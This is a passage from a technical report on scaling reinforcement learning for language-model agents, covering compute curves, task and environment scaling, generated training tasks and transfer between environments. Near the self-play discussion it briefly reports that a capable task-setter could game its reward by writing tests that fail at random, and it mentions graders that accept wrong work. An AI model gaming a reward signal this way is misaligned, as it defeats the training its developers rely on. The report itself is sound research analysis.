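R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. One recipe (an algorithm with all its settings) can beat another by having a higher ceiling or by getting close to its ceiling with less compute.

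Short tests favour efficient recipes, even those with low ceilings. The table shows this for four versions of ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues settled on. The last two columns come from putting their fitted values into the formula.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of gain after 4,000 GPU-hours | After 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 14,000 tokens generated | 0.610 | 2,542 | 70% | 97% |
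| Up to 32,000 tokens generated | 0.645 | 11,272 | 12% | 66% |
| Batch size 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 15% | 66% |
| Much larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 48% | 90% |

A developer who stopped after 4,000 GPU-hours would have rejected both the longer answers and the larger batch, although each raises the performance ceiling.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 put the ceiling at 0.645, and a fit to the whole run put it at 0.655. The difference is within the margin of 0.02 that the researchers estimated from three repeated runs. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, would have predicted a ceiling of 100%. The forecast was easier than it sounds, though, because the fitted curve is almost flat over the second half of the run, rising from 93% of its total gain at 50,000 GPU-hours to 98% at 100,000.

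Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision reduced this mismatch. But when Khatri and colleagues removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved and mainly the efficiency changed. Varying the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch fixed, also made little difference.

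An ordinary GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit. Training typically broke down once 10–15% of rollouts were cut off this way. Long tasks risk the same problem, since agents working through dozens of emails and queries can easily reach such limits.

The ceiling in these experiments applies to one model and one set of problems, so it doesn't show how much new tasks would add. For mathematics, reusing data seems to do little harm at first. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a study of Qwen2.5 models in which up to 25 passes over the same data worked nearly as well as fresh data. Khatri and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming problems and left multi-turn training to future work.

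### Scaling laws from two games

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, October 2026) used scaling laws to choose the settings of a large run as well as to predict its result. The researchers trained small neural networks, not language models, to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with training budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

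The best model size grew with compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 2.7 times larger (measured in operations per frame of the game) and is trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. The best batch size grew with exponents of 0.39 and 0.26, while the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed nearly constant.

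The researchers then tested laws fitted at small budgets on a budget ten times larger. The laws predicted a model size that was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax, but both sizes performed close to the best available. Predicting final performance was harder. Raw game scores extrapolated badly, so the researchers used Elo ratings, calculated by comparing agents' scores on the same levels as if they had played each other. At the largest budget, the ratings were about 80 points lower than predicted in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning such a comparison.

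Craftax was also an exception to the rule that more compute favours a larger model. A larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. In between, the agents had learned to enter a dungeon instead of fighting enemies, which earned less reward. Zheng and colleagues think the smaller network could reuse the capacity it had used for fighting, and it had also seen more frames for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law applies to all environments. A developer training language models could copy their method of fitting a scaling law to small runs and testing it on a larger one, but has no reason to expect the same exponents.

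### Separating tasks, environments and rollouts

Training in more environments can improve tool-using language models. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments in stages from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains shrank after 500 environments. But new environments usually bring new tasks, so results like these can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

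*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tasks, environments and rollouts per task-environment pair one at a time to try to separate their effects. It mainly used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The training covered mathematics with a Python tool, software repair, website tasks, and simulated apps and household chores.

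They converted each success rate p into a loss, L = −log p, which is 1.20 at 30% success and 0.92 at 40%. For each quantity D, they fitted

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

The first term is the reducible part of the loss, which shrinks as D grows and shrinks faster when the exponent α is larger. L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. Doubling D multiplies the reducible term by 2^(−α), a cut of about 25% for α = 0.41. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a Python tool.

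| Quantity varied | Range | Exponent α | Cut in its own reducible term from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 8 to 256 | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 320 to 10,240 | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per task–environment pair | 1 to 32 | 0.11 | 7% |

These percentages are reductions in the reducible terms of the loss, not gains in the success rate. If the reducible term for environments were 0.2, cutting it by 25% would lower the loss by 0.05 and raise a 30% success rate to about 31.5%. A smaller percentage cut can lower the loss more if it applies to a larger term.

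The comparison controls compute well. Every run that varied tasks or environments used about 2 million rollouts and 1,000 updates, so a larger pool meant fewer repeats of each item. Runs that added rollouts used up to 32 times as many tokens, and equalising the tokens lowered the exponent for rollouts further, to 0.08. The three exponents kept the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task that He and colleagues tried, including runs with PPO and with a Llama model. Rewarding intermediate steps had the same effect as multiplying the number of rollouts by 1.4 to 2.1, but did not change the exponents for tasks and environments.

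Other figures from the same study are hard to reconcile with these exponents. In a calibration before the main experiment, success was 28.1% with 64 environments, 30.4% with 128, 31.2% with 256 and 31.5% with 512. With an exponent of 0.41, each doubling should reduce the loss by about three quarters as much as the one before, but in the calibration the ratio was only about a third. Going from 2 to 8 rollouts per pair added 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for a fourfold increase in environments and 3.0 for a fourfold increase in tasks. Two rollouts give GRPO a very poor baseline, which may explain some of the gain from adding rollouts. What a developer should add next seems to depend on what it already has. He and colleagues defend the order of the exponents but not their values.

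### New worlds and new structure

The 0.41 comes from the mathematics setting, where every environment was a version of the same Python tool, so it does not measure the return on new applications. One version kept variables between calls, another discarded them, one split the work across three tools, and one cut off printed output after 200 characters. He and colleagues call such differences structure. A new world, by contrast, is a different repository, website or application with its own contents and rules.

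| What changes | Equivalent for the refund report | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting data | Different customers and orders in the same systems | 0.07 |
| Structure | The same order database, reached through different tools | 0.28 (0.41 in mathematics) |
| World | Another company's order system with its own refund rules | 0.44 |

To compare the effects of worlds and structures, the researchers kept the total at 64 environments and varied the number of structures. On software repair, success was 18.0% with 64 versions of one repository, 22.4% with 32 versions of each of two, 25.2% with 16 of each of four, and 26.1% with 8 of each of eight. In simulated apps, the same change raised success from 28.1% to 36.5%. The fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of worlds cuts the worlds term by 26%, while doubling the number of structures cuts the structures term by 18%, about the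 same as for tasks.

The evidence for scaling the number of environments is limited. The comparison went up to only eight repositories or apps, and the last doubling raised the software repair score by less than one percentage point. The software tests came from SWE-bench Verified, whose graders have the faults OpenAI found. The reinforcement learning did not use that benchmark's repositories, but the starting models had probably been pre-trained on some of their public code.

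*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines an environment as a set of executable rules and argues that agents learn to adapt only if training varies those rules as well as the tasks. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* says that most such work keeps the harness fixed, and proposes varying it too. He et al. would count some harness changes, such as a new set of tools, as new structure.

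### Many tasks in few environments

Adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. He et al. explain that more tasks give the model new goals but don't change how it interacts with the software. A model trained on thousands of tasks in one mailbox and database would repeatedly encounter the same column names, search tool and error messages. It could learn to rely on them, and more tasks in that environment would do little to prepare it for a company whose database works differently.

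It is less clear how few environments are too few. The task exponent fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 with 64 environments and 2 rollouts per pair instead of 256 and 8, so the severe flattening must occur mainly with smaller pools of environments. Office training sets may well be in that range, since one copied application can serve hundreds of tasks.

For a developer with 1,700 tasks in five applications, this seems to favour buying applications. At the middle prices used earlier, another 1,700 tasks would cost $1.7 million and another five applications $380,000. The saving would be smaller than this, however, because new applications would need new tasks as well. He and colleagues wrote tasks in an abstract form that fitted between 9 and 41 environments on average, depending on the type of task, but an expert's refund report, with a grader that looks up particular orders, fits only the system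 it was written for.

### How much synthetic data a mixture can take

Developers can generate synthetic data cheaply, and He and colleagues measured how much of it they could mix with a "real" pool before success, after peaking, fell 5% below its level with real data alone. They express this limit as a ratio of synthetic to real data.

| Type of data | Ratio with the best result | Limit | Synthetic share at the limit |
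|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 2.4 to 1 | 9.4 to 1 | 90% |
| Tasks | 1.1 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| Rollouts | 0.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

As the synthetic share grew, rollouts drifted away from the real data fastest and environments slowest. The proposed explanation is that each type of data has different constraints. A synthetic environment is a program, so it has to run correctly at every step of a rollout. A synthetic task only needs a reward that a grader can check, and may still be unrealistic or too easy. Synthetic rollouts come from a model and repeat its patterns.

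The limits are approximate at best. For tasks, the study puts the point where success falls back to the real-data level at 4.0 to 1, which is past the point where success is already 5% below that level. This is impossible if success falls steadily. The study also uses "real" loosely, because the mathematics problems used for training were themselves synthetic. Developers therefore can't use these ratios to decide how many generated office tasks to mix with expert-written ones. That would require experiments on office tasks.

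### Dividing a budget

He and colleagues used their exponents and the compute each factor requires to work out how to allocate a larger compute budget. For ten times the compute, their formula gives about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.35 times as many rollouts per pair and a model 1.8 times as large.

The researchers fitted the formula on smaller runs, then used it to plan a run with a 14-billion-parameter model at four times the largest compute budget in the fit. The formula predicted 51.7% success, and the run achieved 51.3%. Splitting the data budget equally gave 47.3%, and spending nearly all of it on repeated rollouts gave 42.9%. The rollout-heavy plan was a weak baseline because it also kept the model, the tasks and the environments small. According to the researchers, their plan has the same effect as using 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute. With small budgets,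 the three plans finished within about one percentage point of each other.

The plan depends heavily on prices, which it assumes are $4.10 for a generated environment and $0.18 for a generated task. With the higher running costs of software repair, environments lost their advantage over tasks. New environments were the best purchase only up to about $40 each, and He and colleagues concede that a repository with a working harness and grader probably costs more. A simple copy of a website sells for about $20,000. However, expert-written tasks cost thousands of times more than generated ones. The $40 limit equals the price of about 220 generated tasks, while $20,000 would buy only 20 expert-written tasks at $1,000 each. A developer that buys from experts would have to redo the calculation with its own prices, and could well find that new environments are still a good purchase.

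### Whether the cheap gains are ending

All these experiments are much smaller than the training of a leading commercial model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published charts to argue that reinforcement learning scales poorly at that level. He compares two ways of using compute: training a model for longer with reinforcement learning, and letting the finished model write more reasoning before it answers.

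OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed how scores on a mathematics test rose with the compute used for answering and with the compute used for reinforcement learning. With 100 times more compute for answering, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times more for reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the second slope as half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more training compute. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

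Developers could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning at first with a relatively small increase in total compute, because they started from so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained without imitation, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the combined compute for both stages by only a third. Another tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about 3.5. Ord cites an xAI chart suggesting that Grok 4, in July 2025, already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total by 5.5.

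Ord also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times more pre-training, would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. No developer could afford a millionfold increase, so future gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost each time a customer uses the model.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but disagrees about how long the costs last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token,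 the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on them.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the 10,000-fold figure rests on very little data. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, so Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Small differences in the slope change the estimate considerably. A rise of exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase would imply about 4,000 times more compute, not 10,000. Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used, though some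 of that advantage may reflect the instability of the GRPO run. Epoch AI also expects that better and more varied tasks and environments have improved returns since o3.

The study by He and colleagues gives some support to that last point, but the saving it found, at most 1.7-fold, is far smaller than a factor of 10,000. The falling price of answers doesn't refute Ord's claim about training either, because it makes an existing ability cheaper to use, while Ord is concerned with the cost of the next improvement. The two positions differ most on whether better methods and data can keep steepening the curve. Settling that would require training curves from recent frontier models, which developers keep confidential.

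Ord has since predicted, in *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord*, an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards, not in 2026, so continued progress during 2026 doesn't count against this prediction. He adds that reinforcement learning improves only those abilities whose rewards can be verified.

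## Experiments that replace human-written tasks with generated ones

In all three training budgets worked out earlier, human-made tasks and application copies cost more than the compute, so developers have good reason to have models make them instead. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that turns a request, such as one for ten email-management tasks of medium difficulty, into environments with graders. It produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. It is harder to establish how many such tasks are sound, and whether a model learns as much from them as from human-written tasks.

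### Where generated tasks come from

When a programmer fixes a bug in a public repository, the project's history often records the bug report, the fix and new tests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), describes collecting millions of such records from GitHub. The developers filtered them with rules and a judging model, then used an agent to build environments by installing each project's software. They kept an environment only if the original fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others, which left tens of thousands. This method avoids the need to write new tasks for training, but it still relies on code and bug fixes that people wrote.

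**Inserting faults.** A model can also break working software, so that the original code serves as the answer. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a model deletes code or undoes old changes, then weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The model that repairs the code receives the missing tests as its instruction. As one check, the pipeline restores each damaged file on its own. If no failing test then passes, that file did not contribute to the bug, and the pipeline rejects the task. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and these bugs were the least useful for training.

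**Writing the whole environment.** Office work rarely comes with a public history and tests, so a model has to write the environment as well as the task. DeepSeek's agent starts from a category such as travel planning, fills a database with information from the web and writes tools for reading it. It then writes a simple task with a solution program and a checking program. The solution can reach the database only through the tools, so that the task can be solved with what the trained model will have. The agent revises the programs until the solution passes the check, then makes the task harder and repeats the process.

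DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on these tasks and kept only those with at least one success in 100 attempts. The table compares them with the other agent tasks in the report.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Problems solved with code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
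| General tool use | 4,417, in 1,827 environments | Generated | Generated |

Models generated the instructions for 64% of the tasks, but both the instructions and the environment for only 5%.

DeepSeek's success filter, like buyers' minimum pass rates, doesn't catch graders that accept wrong work. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, also keeps only tasks that a capable model can solve, which limits how hard they can be. *EnvHarness* (2026) notes that developers have to generate far more environments than they need and filter them heavily, and even this doesn't guarantee correctness.

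**Self-play.** One model sets tasks for another, or the same model plays both roles, and training updates the task-setter as well as the solver. Wei and colleagues reward the task-setter according to s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1; −0.8 if s is 0 or 1; −1 if the bug fails the checks

The task-setter gets a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for one it fixes in four of eight. This is meant to make tasks harder as the solver improves, but rewarding the task-setter just for passing the checks worked almost as well. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than continuing to make new ones, so the benefit seems to come more from fresh bugs, or from practice at making them, than from controlling difficulty.

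### One pipeline from repository to accepted task

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), published in November, introduces a pipeline called RepoFactory. Its tasks ask a model to rebuild an entire Python project from a written specification. RepoFactory makes each task in five steps:

1. It finds public projects with their own tests, at least five source files and fewer than 40,000 lines of code. It excludes projects used in established coding benchmarks and those that need outside services, a graphical interface or special hardware.
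2. An agent installs the project in a container. The project stays in the pool only if all its tests pass without network access.
3. An agent writes the specification and lists the function and class names that the tests expect. A program checks the list against the tests and sends back any omissions.
4. The grader runs on the original project, which must get full marks, and on the untouched starting workspace, which must get zero.
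5. In the Environment Evolution Loop, an agent repairs tasks that fail step 4 and tries to make the others more demanding, for up to 12 rounds.

Allowing up to three repair attempts roughly doubled the number of projects that produced valid environments, from 169 to 347 of the 500 sampled after the initial filtering. Many of the projects rejected without repair were usable, but the agent had made mistakes in setting up the task.

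To judge whether a valid task has become more demanding, the loop measures the original code instead of having a model attempt the task. It tries to maximise

Q = A × C × S

where A is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise. C measures how interconnected the code is. It equals R/N², where N is the number of functions and R is the number of ordered pairs in which one function leads to the other through calls, with each function also paired with itself. S measures size:

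S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside packages used) − 2

A project with 4,200 lines, roughly the median, and nine outside packages has an S of about 2.6.

These measures take almost no computation, but they are crude. A project with 100 functions that never call one another has a C of 100/10,000, or 0.01, which meets the loop's threshold. Neither measure reflects whether anyone would want the software. However, S does track difficulty. The model that supplied the training examples fully solved the task in 23.0% of its attempts in the fifth of environments with the lowest S, and in 13.4% in the fifth with the highest.

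RepoFactory produced 10,159 environments. Qwen3.8-Max, a large model, attempted each one five times, for about 50,800 attempts in total. The researchers kept 10,947 attempts that scored above 0.5 and passed quality checks. These came from 5,577 environments, so almost half of the 10,159 contributed no training examples.

The paper doesn't give a cost in dollars. Mechanize's calculation implies a price of $1.50 per attempt for rollouts of 100,000 tokens and $7.50 for rollouts of 500,000. At those prices, the attempts would cost about $76,000–381,000, or $7–35 for each example kept, not counting the cost of building and repairing the environments. Tasks written by experts usually sell for $200–2,000 each.

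All the gains come from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model trained to imitate the 10,947 attempts, improved from 23.8% to 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, which also tests whether models can build whole repositories. Without the evolution loop it reached 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the basic pipeline. The score rose by about four points per thousand environments, with no sign of levelling off. But the graders were used only to select good examples, so the experiment doesn't test how well they would hold up under reinforcement learning.

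### Terminal tasks written from nothing

*LiteCoder-Terminal* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) generates tasks without using existing repositories. A model receives a description of an area, such as networking or data science, and writes a request that a user might send. A filter removes vague or impractical requests, then five agents in turn specify the files and formats, build the container, write a solution, write the tests, and set time and memory limits. The agent that writes the tests has to come up with a lazy attempt that might pass and an unusual but correct attempt that might fail, then revise the tests to deal with both. The automatic check after each stage confirms only that the expected files exist, which is much weaker than RepoFactory's check of the grader against a known solution.

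The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning. Two MiniMax models produced 11,255 attempts, averaging 27 turns, and a judging model had removed those that repeated failed commands, ignored errors or gave up too soon. The table shows average first-attempt success on three versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Starting model | Before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.6% | 13.7% |
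| Qwen3, 30 billion | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 10.1% | 27.2% |

As a control, the researchers retrained the smallest model ten times, each time leaving out one of the ten areas. Its average fell by 0.3 to 2.5 points, so no single area accounted for the gain.

The filter judged behaviour rather than test results, so these gains are little evidence of how well the generated graders work. In a smaller experiment that did use the graders, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model made two attempts in each of 602 environments. Where the two passed different shares of the tests, the researchers trained the model to prefer the better one. This method, direct multi-turn preference optimization, resembles reinforcement learning but uses a fixed set of attempts instead of collecting new ones as the model changes. Average success rose from 13.7% to 14.5%, with a slight fall on one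 of the three benchmarks. Scores on another varied by almost two points between runs, so this is weak evidence that the graders work well.

### Self-play in existing software

In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026), all the self-play gains come from reinforcement learning with GRPO. A "proposer" explores an application, states a task and carries it out. The system saves the state of the software after each subtask the proposer declares and at the end. A "solver" then gets only the written description of the task. Its reward is 1 if it reaches the same final state, and otherwise the share of subtasks whose saved states it reached. The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver completes half the time, with bonuses for subtasks and for varied actions.

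Nobody has to write a grader because the proposer's own work serves as the answer key, but that work can be wrong. If the proposer omits one refund from a report but describes the task as "list every March refund", a correct report would fail. The filter checks that the applications or objects named in the description appeared in the proposer's attempt, but doesn't check whether the description is accurate. The share of proposals passing this filter rose from about 45% to 80% during training, mostly because the tasks were better formed.

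The table shows success rates on household chores (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and AppWorld. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld results are for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the AppWorld results are for one with 30 billion.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Self-play | RL on human-written tasks | Self-play, then RL on human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
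| ALFWorld | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

The last column includes 200 extra training steps from self-play, so some of its advantage may come from longer training. On AppWorld, a proposer that wrote tasks without exploring first led to 29.5% success. Exploration raised this to 45.8%, and subtasks raised it to 59.7%. Adding subtasks changed both the tasks and the rewards, so the experiment can't separate those two effects.

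Self-play can also go wrong in ways that its own scores don't reflect. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to insert and fix bugs in short Python programs. The model's success on realistic bugs rose and then fell, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. Tests can confirm that a change breaks a program, but not that a programmer would plausibly make that mistake.

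The remedy was to mix 900 reference bugs into training and reward the task-setter for making similar ones. This raised the average repair rate to 36.1%, from 29.1% with ordinary self-play. As few as 50 reference bugs also helped. Most of the gain was on bugs in code written by models. The rate on bugs that people had introduced rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a difference of about two of the 127 test programs.

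Generated tasks may also be too hard to learn from. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, had a model make four attempts at each of 63 generated repair tasks. All four failed on 47 tasks and all four succeeded on three, leaving only 13 with the mixed results GRPO needs. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. The researchers therefore combined supervised fine-tuning on the stronger model's repairs with reinforcement learning on tasks that had mixed results.

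This method started from 101 real issues and raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play alone reached 29.1%. Imitating a teacher on more than 6,500 tasks from an existing synthetic set reached 30.8%, so imitation without self-play achieved most of the gain on this benchmark.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues explain why they wouldn't run self-play indefinitely. A capable task-setter could write a test that fails at random, and so reach its target success rate whatever the solver does. It could also keep producing longer versions of one kind of problem, such as multiplication, without teaching the solver anything else. They recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions.

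### Generated and human-written tasks on the same budget

The same study provides the closest comparison on equal compute. It used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model in the same containers, with the same settings, for 150 steps each. One copy received issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The other, trained by self-play, received only the repositories and created its own bugs. The self-play copy scored higher throughout training, and it gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro over the starting model.

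In Explorer-Zero, by contrast, human-written tasks beat self-play on all three benchmarks. The kind of human-written task may explain the difference. The issues in the software study were largely a by-product of ordinary development, whereas AppWorld's creators designed its training tasks for the benchmark, together with the test tasks.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* also compares RepoFactory with six open datasets, using the same teacher and about 11,000 attempts from each. On NL2Repo-Bench, which tests building whole repositories, RepoFactory scored 46.4% and the best alternative 25.2%, but the alternatives consist largely of repairs to existing software. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs, the lead was much smaller, at 72.2% to 68.8%. None of the six datasets consists of tasks commissioned from experts.

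No published experiment appears to spend the same amount of money on generated and expert-written office tasks. Such a comparison would have to count compute as well as purchase price. By purchase price alone, one $1,000 expert task costs as much as about 13,000 environments at ClawEnvKit's 8 cents each. With $480 of compute added for each task, the same total budget covers only about three generated tasks for each expert one.

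### What people still supply

These methods greatly reduce the human work per task, but each still relies on people's earlier work or decisions.

| Method | Starting material | Source of the correct answer | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's mined repairs | Public issues and fixes | The project's own fix and tests | What counts as a usable issue |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Working repositories | The original code and its tests | How to break the software |
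| RepoFactory | Projects with tests | The original project, sometimes revised by an agent | Whole-project tasks and the formula for Q |
| LiteCoder-Terminal | Ten areas of work | A model's solution and tests | The areas and the rules for feasible tasks |
| Explorer-Zero | Applications that people built | The state the proposer reached | Rewards for difficulty, subtasks and variety |

The environments behind Explorer-Zero took a lot of human effort to build. Liu and colleagues cite a report by AppWorld's creators that generating its data took people five months of work. In specialised fields, the starting material may have to come from practitioners. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which trains a model for semiconductor engineering, generates its environments from real work scenarios that experts have reviewed.

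For the refund report, a model could invent the customers, emails and orders, then calculate the exact total from those records. But the records wouldn't show whether a particular company counts a goodwill voucher as a refund, or whether the 500-euro approval limit applies before or after tax. If the model guesses, the instruction, solution and grader can be consistent with one another and still teach the wrong rule. An accountant has to settle each rule, but only once, and a model can then apply it to thousands of invented mailboxes.

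## Controlled experiments on transfer between environments

A developer that has trained a model on refund reports will probably also want it to handle expense claims, or refund reports in another company's software. Researchers measure whether a skill transfers by training a model in one environment and testing it in others.

Xi and colleagues did this with five environments and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used GRPO to train a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. Two of the environments, WebShop and ALFWorld, are the simulated shop and household described earlier. In SearchQA the model answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it crafts items in a text version of Minecraft, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms and picks things up. Scores are out of 100 and are averaged over eight attempts at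 each test task.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The first test used only one environment. Xi and colleagues classified tasks as easy or hard by how often the 7-billion-parameter starting model succeeded at them, then trained the model on each group in separate runs. The table gives the model's scores on hard test tasks. The last column shows the gain from training on easy tasks divided by the gain from training on hard tasks.

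| Environment | Starting model | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gain from easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard tasks by 60.1 points. Much of what the model learned was probably how to operate the shop, such as which actions exist, what the replies mean and when to stop. The smaller model's results in BabyAI are consistent with this explanation. After training on easy tasks, it took 4.2 turns per attempt instead of 10.8 and wrote about a quarter as many tokens.

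Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. That order gave the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, so the evidence for it is modest.

### From one environment to another

Transfer to other environments was far weaker. Each row below represents one copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, and bold marks the environment it trained in.

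| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
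| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Training in WebShop added 57.9 points in WebShop and an average of 4.8 points in other environments. Across all five copies of the model, the average gain was 41.5 points in the environment where a copy was trained and 3.4 points in the others. BabyAI, where every copy improved, accounted for more than 60% of the gain in other environments. Without BabyAI as a test environment, that gain averaged about 1.7 points.

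Xi and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between environments in the background knowledge a task needs, the form of the observations, and the available actions. SearchQA training helped a lot in WebShop because both involve searching. The starting model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search bar, whereas the model trained on SearchQA wrote shorter queries and picked the relevant details out of the results. They think ALFWorld is hard to transfer to because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives a model new to the environment no hint about what to try instead.

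The copy trained on BabyAI did worst, with its WebShop score falling from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the model had come to depend on this list. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

The experiment changes the training environment while holding the starting model, algorithm and test tasks fixed, so it is good evidence that the environment matters. It can't show which property of the environment is responsible, because the five environments differ in their knowledge, observations, actions, rewards and number of training tasks, which ranges from 444 in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA. Removing the action list from BabyAI and training again would directly test the dependence explanation.

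### Changing one property at a time

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated laboratory work) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), repeating each run three times.

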